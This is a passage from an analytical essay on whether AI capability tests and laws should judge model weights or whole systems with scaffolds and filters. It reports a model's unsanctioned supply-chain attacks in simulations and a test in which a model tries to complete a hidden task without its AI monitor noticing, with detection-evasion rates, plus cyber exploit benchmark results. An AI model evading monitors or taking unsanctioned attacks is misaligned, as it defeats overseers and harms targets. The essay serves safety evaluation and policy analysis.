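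The argument assumes that better scaffolds don't speed up other AI progress. Impressive agents might attract investors who would also fund larger training runs, which could use up the time gained. The argument also assumes that the neglected scaffold improvements would still work on later models. Developers now train many useful habits into the weights, which is probably why a minimal harness is enough for near-perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified. A scaffold that helped a 2024 model may therefore do nothing for a 2026 one.

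It is also unclear how large the overhang is today. Companies now put a lot of effort into harnesses, and METR found no measurable advantage for Claude Code or Codex over its own harnesses on long tasks. But two existing settings nearly tripled Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so testers can still miss large gains. The overhang probably varies from task to task.

We also can't estimate it by multiplying the gains from separate scaffolds. Solved examples gave a gain of more than a factor of 26 on one test, and chain of thought gave about 9 on another, but we shouldn't expect the two together to give 234. Davidson and colleagues suspect that returns diminish as people add improvements on the same task. They also think that some methods, such as taking the most common answer, may be one-time gains, while tools and agent designs have more room to improve.

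### What each curve is good for

The system curve is the better guide to what AI does in the world, because people can use only the prompts and harnesses that exist, whether they are solving word problems with PaLM or replacing a worker. Actual use will usually lag behind even the system curve, because the highest-scoring scaffold may be too expensive for everyday work, and few people would pay for 80 times as much computing to answer an ordinary question.

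The weights curve is more useful as a warning. In the January and June case, the weights existed five months before the harness that took them from 20 tasks to 60. Someone who estimated in January that a better harness could reach 60 would have had five months to prepare, whereas the system curve would not have shown the increase until June.

That delay can also be shorter than the time between models, because the missing scaffold might be eight solved problems that an outsider could type in an afternoon.

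The weights curve can't be known when the warning would be most useful, because its latest points reflect only the scaffolds that exist so far. Forecasters can allow for this by treating a new model as if its developer had used more computing to train it. How much more depends heavily on the task. Davidson and colleagues' estimates for chain-of-thought prompting range from 1.2 times as much on a broad test of knowledge to more than 67 times as much on a toy exercise, joining the last letters of the words in a name.

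Testers can better estimate how much a model's scores will rise after release by retesting older models. They could run two-year-old weights in today's best harnesses and see how far the scores had risen, much as epidemiologists learn how much recent case counts usually grow as late reports arrive. They would have to use tasks that the scaffold developers hadn't seen and match the computing used in the original tests, or they would mistake leaked answers and extra attempts for hidden ability. They would also need access to the old weights, and companies often withdraw older models.

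## What safety tests and laws take the unit to be

Anyone who tests an AI product for safety has to decide whether to leave its safeguards on. For example, Harding and Sharadin describe a chatbot whose perfect content filter "masks" the model's ability to produce hate speech. Testing the chatbot's output could reveal that ability only with the filter off.

A school choosing a chatbot for its pupils should assess it with its filter, since pupils can't remove the filter. Someone planning for the theft of the weights should assess the model alone, because a thief would have no reason to install the filter. The school can be right that the chatbot can't write hate speech even though the model without the filter can.

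We judge people's skills the same way. Harding and Sharadin imagine an auctioneer who employs Kevin to spot forgeries and shows him only vases he has seen before. The auctioneer can rely on Kevin even if Kevin can't detect Ming forgeries in general, but a museum that receives unfamiliar vases should test him on new ones before hiring him.

Safety testers also want to know what a person could do with a model's help, which Harding and Sharadin treat as a separate claim from what the model can do by itself. An inexperienced programmer might create malware with help from a model that couldn't create it alone. Harding and Sharadin add that a single success may be enough to cause concern when an ability is harmful, so the reliability required should depend on the ability.

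### One set of weights, several products

In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which reports its pre-release tests, the two have identical weights and differ only in their safeguards. Fable is for general use and blocks risky requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only people and organisations vetted by Anthropic can use it directly. Mythos also powers Claude Security, which scans a company's code for flaws and suggests fixes. Any Claude Enterprise customer can use Claude Security, including companies that Anthropic hasn't vetted for Mythos.

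Anthropic tests one version of the model, Mythos, to measure what it calls the model's underlying capabilities, and another, Fable, to measure what ordinary customers get.

In cybersecurity, the two versions are very different. A small detector reads Fable's internal signals during every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block them. When a request is blocked, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead on most of Anthropic's interfaces, so the product customers use there includes two sets of Claude weights. The blocking system activated consistently on all of Anthropic's cyber tests, so Anthropic concludes that Fable performs almost identically to Opus 4.8 on such tasks and gives no separate cyber scores for it.

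Anthropic ran the cyber tests on Mythos with its safeguards off. One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and counts how many of 16 steps towards a working attack the model completes. Mythos averaged 11.8 steps when it worked without interruption, and 12.6 when the harness prompted it to keep trying each time it stopped early. Across both settings, it produced a complete attack in 222 of 410 attempts.

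These results matter to anyone worried about stolen weights, but they affect Fable's customers only if somebody can get past its filters. Anthropic describes doing so as extremely difficult but not impossible. Fable therefore lacks the ability only while its filters work.

Safeguards may also affect harmless work. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of difficult command-line tasks, Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8%, although they share weights and Anthropic ran both in Claude Code. Anthropic doesn't explain the gap. Fable's filters may have interrupted some tasks, and chance could account for part of the difference, since each score has a standard error of about two points.

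For some biology tests, Anthropic used an earlier version of the model without safeguards, from the same training process, because the finished model's refusals would have lowered its scores. The earlier version has different weights, so it is a different model by Harding and Sharadin's definition. Anthropic considers it representative of the finished model. The assumption is reasonable, but some of the evidence about the released weights still comes from weights that nobody outside the testing programme will use.

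### Tests with the filters switched off

Outside testers face the same choice. In a cyber test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the developers' filters and gave the models access to the open internet, to match what a capable human attacker could do. OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was among the models tested, says AISI disabled Sol's filters "to measure underlying capability". AISI notes that the public doesn't get the models in these conditions.

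AISI removed only one part of the scaffold, so it did not test the weights alone, although "underlying capability" sounds like a property of the weights. Sol still had instructions to act as a cybersecurity expert, a simulated network to attack and the means to download tools. AISI chose this scaffold to resemble an attacker's, so its results are better evidence of what Sol can do for an attacker than of what it can do for a customer whose requests go through the filters.

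In September, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack tampers with software that the target relies on. The comparison is between models, so it doesn't show how much Astra's behaviour depends on its safeguards or its harness. It also measures what Astra does without being asked, rather than what it can do on request.

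### Models and systems in law

The European Union's AI Act defines models and systems separately. An AI system is a machine-based system that works out from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. A general-purpose AI model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and companies can build it into many different systems. According to the Act's preamble, a model becomes a system only when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. This is close to the distinction between weights and the system around them, although the Act doesn't list which components belong to the model.

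The EU AI Act places its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on developers of models with "systemic risk". These developers must test the models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps), though the developer can contest this. The total includes only computation used to make the weights, so a better harness doesn't increase it, however much it raises the model's scores.

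Scaffolds come in by other routes. The European Commission can also place a model in the group because of its capabilities, and one of the criteria is which tools the model has access to. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply, goes further. Developers who sign it agree to do the following:

- They test with techniques that minimise the risk of missing a capability, and that match what realistic attackers could do.
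- They use scaffolding and tools like those in the products planned for the model, or those already in use with similar models.
- They leave a safety margin for missed capabilities and for improvements after the test.
- They update their risk report if the model's capabilities change materially, for example because it gains new tools or more computing per answer.

The Code regulates the model but has developers test it inside plausible systems, which broadly fits the relative view. A better scaffold can also require a new assessment, but only if the developer notices it and judges that it matters.

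California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, also called SB 53, applies to "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, ten times the European figure. The count includes later fine-tuning and other material modifications, but it still measures the computing power used to make the model. California's definition of an AI model begins by calling it "an engineered or machine-based system", so the word "system" in a law may not mean the weights and scaffold together.

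SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes harm that a frontier model causes in combination with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. This would exclude harm from a system like the theory-of-mind harness in which ordinary code answered every question and GPT-5.4-mini answered none. Most cases will be harder to judge because the model and the software both contribute and neither would have succeeded alone.

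New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended in 2026 to largely follow California's law. Like that law, it places its duties on the developers of frontier models. Both laws therefore use the weights to determine whom to regulate, but leave developers considerable freedom in how they test their models.

### What the developers' thresholds cover

*Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes the frameworks that companies wrote for themselves as a foundation for the European, Californian and New York laws. These frameworks set thresholds, which are levels of dangerous capability that call for stronger safeguards.

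Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states most of its thresholds in terms of "AI systems". One threshold covers systems that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical or biological weapons. But when Anthropic applies this threshold to Mythos 5.1, it asks whether "a model" has the ability. The threshold concerns what people can achieve with AI help, so it is closest to Harding and Sharadin's claims about users.

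Anthropic tested this partly by having people use the model. In one exercise, five biologists with doctorates worked with language-model specialists on a harmless but related problem: protecting crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders couldn't reliably distinguish the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of general biologists, and seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. In Anthropic's other tests, users who knew how to challenge the model were more likely to catch its mistakes. So the model's contribution depends partly on the person using it, much as it depends on a harness.

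Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that can automate AI research. The company would consider it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The threshold would also be met if AI progress doubled in speed and automation was a plausible cause, which Anthropic would have to judge from the whole company's results.

OpenAI applies its thresholds to the model and then designs safeguards for how the model is used. In 2026, it concluded that Astra had reached its "critical" level for cybersecurity. Astra had built an attack that escaped a web browser's protective sandbox when the browser opened a file, and had combined several flaws in an operating system to gain full control of the system. OpenAI says its safeguards must therefore address both misuse by people and unauthorised actions by Astra itself.

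The April 2025 edition of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for tests with the best available scaffolds, the strongest settings and a version of the model that rarely refuses. It treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do, since scaffolds keep improving. It also calls for assessing OpenAI's own agents if they substantially advance what AI can do, and for a new assessment when OpenAI significantly changes how people can use an existing model. It doesn't list scaffolds written by outsiders as a reason for an assessment.

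The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework applies its thresholds to models or systems. The company aims to test each model with suitable scaffolding, so that the tests also cover systems people are likely to build with the model. It sets an alert level below each threshold, and may lower that level or test more often if progress is faster than expected.

To account for better scaffolds, the October 2024 edition of Anthropic's policy called for a full reassessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. The company counted improvements in months because it had no better measure. The 2026 policy relies instead on regular Risk Reports, each covering all of Anthropic's models at the time, and on updates between reports. A regular report gives the company a reason to reconsider an old model, but a new harness may be in use for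 months before the next report.

A developer that intends to elicit its models' capabilities well can still leave well-known scaffolds out of its safety tests. Anthropic's log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review, which found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as chain-of-thought prompting and choosing the best of several answers. Wei and colleagues had published their chain-of-thought results more than two years earlier. Anthropic thought the risk that it had substantially underestimated its models was low.

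### If the weights are the unit

If the dangerous ability belongs to the weights, the decisive moment is when they leave the developer's control. Until then, the developer can respond to a dangerous new harness by changing filters, limiting access or withdrawing the model. Once someone publishes or steals the weights, the developer can do none of these. Anthropic's policy accordingly recommends that developers show that neither their products nor the theft of their weights would make a catastrophe significantly more likely.

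A test before release must allow for scaffolds that nobody has written yet. An earlier edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model with ordinary safeguards if its capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Under the first edition, tests were supposed to give warning while a model was at least a factor of six below a dangerous level in effective training compute. By October 2024, Anthropic had admitted that its techniques couldn't confidently predict such a buffer, and that its tests in one field hadn't been designed to establish it.

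By Davidson and colleagues' estimates, a sixfold margin would have more than covered the gain from chain-of-thought prompting on most of Anthropic's published tests, but not on grade-school mathematics. A single margin for every ability is therefore probably too strict for some and too lenient for others.

In the January and June case, the developer releases any model that solves fewer than 50 of the 100 tasks. A margin of 25 points would lower the limit to 25, and the January model, which solved 20, would still pass. Only a margin of 30 points or more would have stopped its release. Suppose the testers had put three older models in new harnesses and found gains of 10, 25 and 40 points. The largest gain would have justified a margin of 40 points, enough to stop the release, but the average gain would have justified only 25.

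The main objection to such margins is that nobody can say how large they should be. A better harness than any the testers tried is always possible, and a developer who allowed for every possible harness could never release anything. A margin can also make a developer responsible for an invention that somebody else might make years later.

One reply is that the margin has to cover only what realistic attackers could build before the next test, which might be a few months away for a model on the developer's own servers. The developer can also still sell a model that crosses the line if it adds stronger safeguards, as Anthropic did with Fable. This reply is much weaker for weights that anyone can download. The developer can't recall them after a later test, so the margin has to cover the whole period in which people might use them. That could rule out open models that would do far more good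 than harm, a loss that may be justified only for the most dangerous abilities.

### If the system is the unit

Some risks clearly depend on more than the weights, such as the risk that a model could secretly do something harmful while another AI model monitors it. Anthropic measures this with LinuxArena, in which the model tries to complete a hidden task without the monitor noticing. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 performed 1.6 to 2.1 times as well as an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview.

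But Anthropic had also replaced the monitor, Claude Opus 4.6, with the stronger Opus 4.8. Against the new monitor, Mythos 5.1 went undetected 22% of the time with its private reasoning off and 13.9% with it on. Against the old monitor, Mythos Preview went undetected 15% of the time in both settings. Anthropic concludes that Mythos 5.1 isn't significantly better at undermining its current oversight than Mythos Preview was at undermining the oversight in place when it was deployed. Although the model had become better at hiding, the model and monitor together were about as safe as before.

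The problem with treating the system as the unit is that people other than the model's developer also build systems around it. Suppose a small company connects a general-purpose model to a harness that looks for flaws in its customers' networks. The model's developer tested the model in its own harness, where it couldn't complete an attack. The small company never tested for dangerous capabilities because it thinks of itself as a maker of security software. Together, the model and the small company's harness can break into networks that neither company considered.

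The extra part might be very simple. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a lower cyber tier for models that still need human input to complete large operations and a higher tier for models that can carry them out autonomously. Anthropic places Mythos 5.1 in the lower tier. Yet some of that input is simply telling the model to continue, which the ExploitBench harness did automatically. That raised the score only slightly, but a harness that could also supply plans and check results might replace much more of the human's work.

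Current law would probably miss the small company. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model counts as a model provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute, and building a harness uses no training compute. The company would be the provider of an AI system, but the EU AI Act's strict rules for "high-risk" systems depend mainly on a system's purpose, such as screening job applicants, rather than its capability.

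Lawmakers could require anyone who builds a harness to test it. The objection is that this would burden thousands of small companies, students and hobbyists. Most lack the expertise to test for dangerous capabilities, and few could get a version of the model with its filters off. If every change to a harness required new tests, hardly anyone could comply.

A workable approach is for the developer and builders to share the testing. The developer can test its model in a wide range of harnesses and tell builders which kinds of tools would make it dangerous. A builder would then need to run tests only when adding one of those tools, such as software for attacking networks. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can also watch for harnesses doing something dangerous, whoever wrote them, and pay particular attention to large customers.

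The same division is much harder to enforce for open weights. A hobbyist who downloads a model and writes a harness at home has no contract with the developer, and nobody else sees the harness run. The developer's tests may then be the only ones anyone runs, so they would need the same margin for future harnesses as if the weights were the unit.
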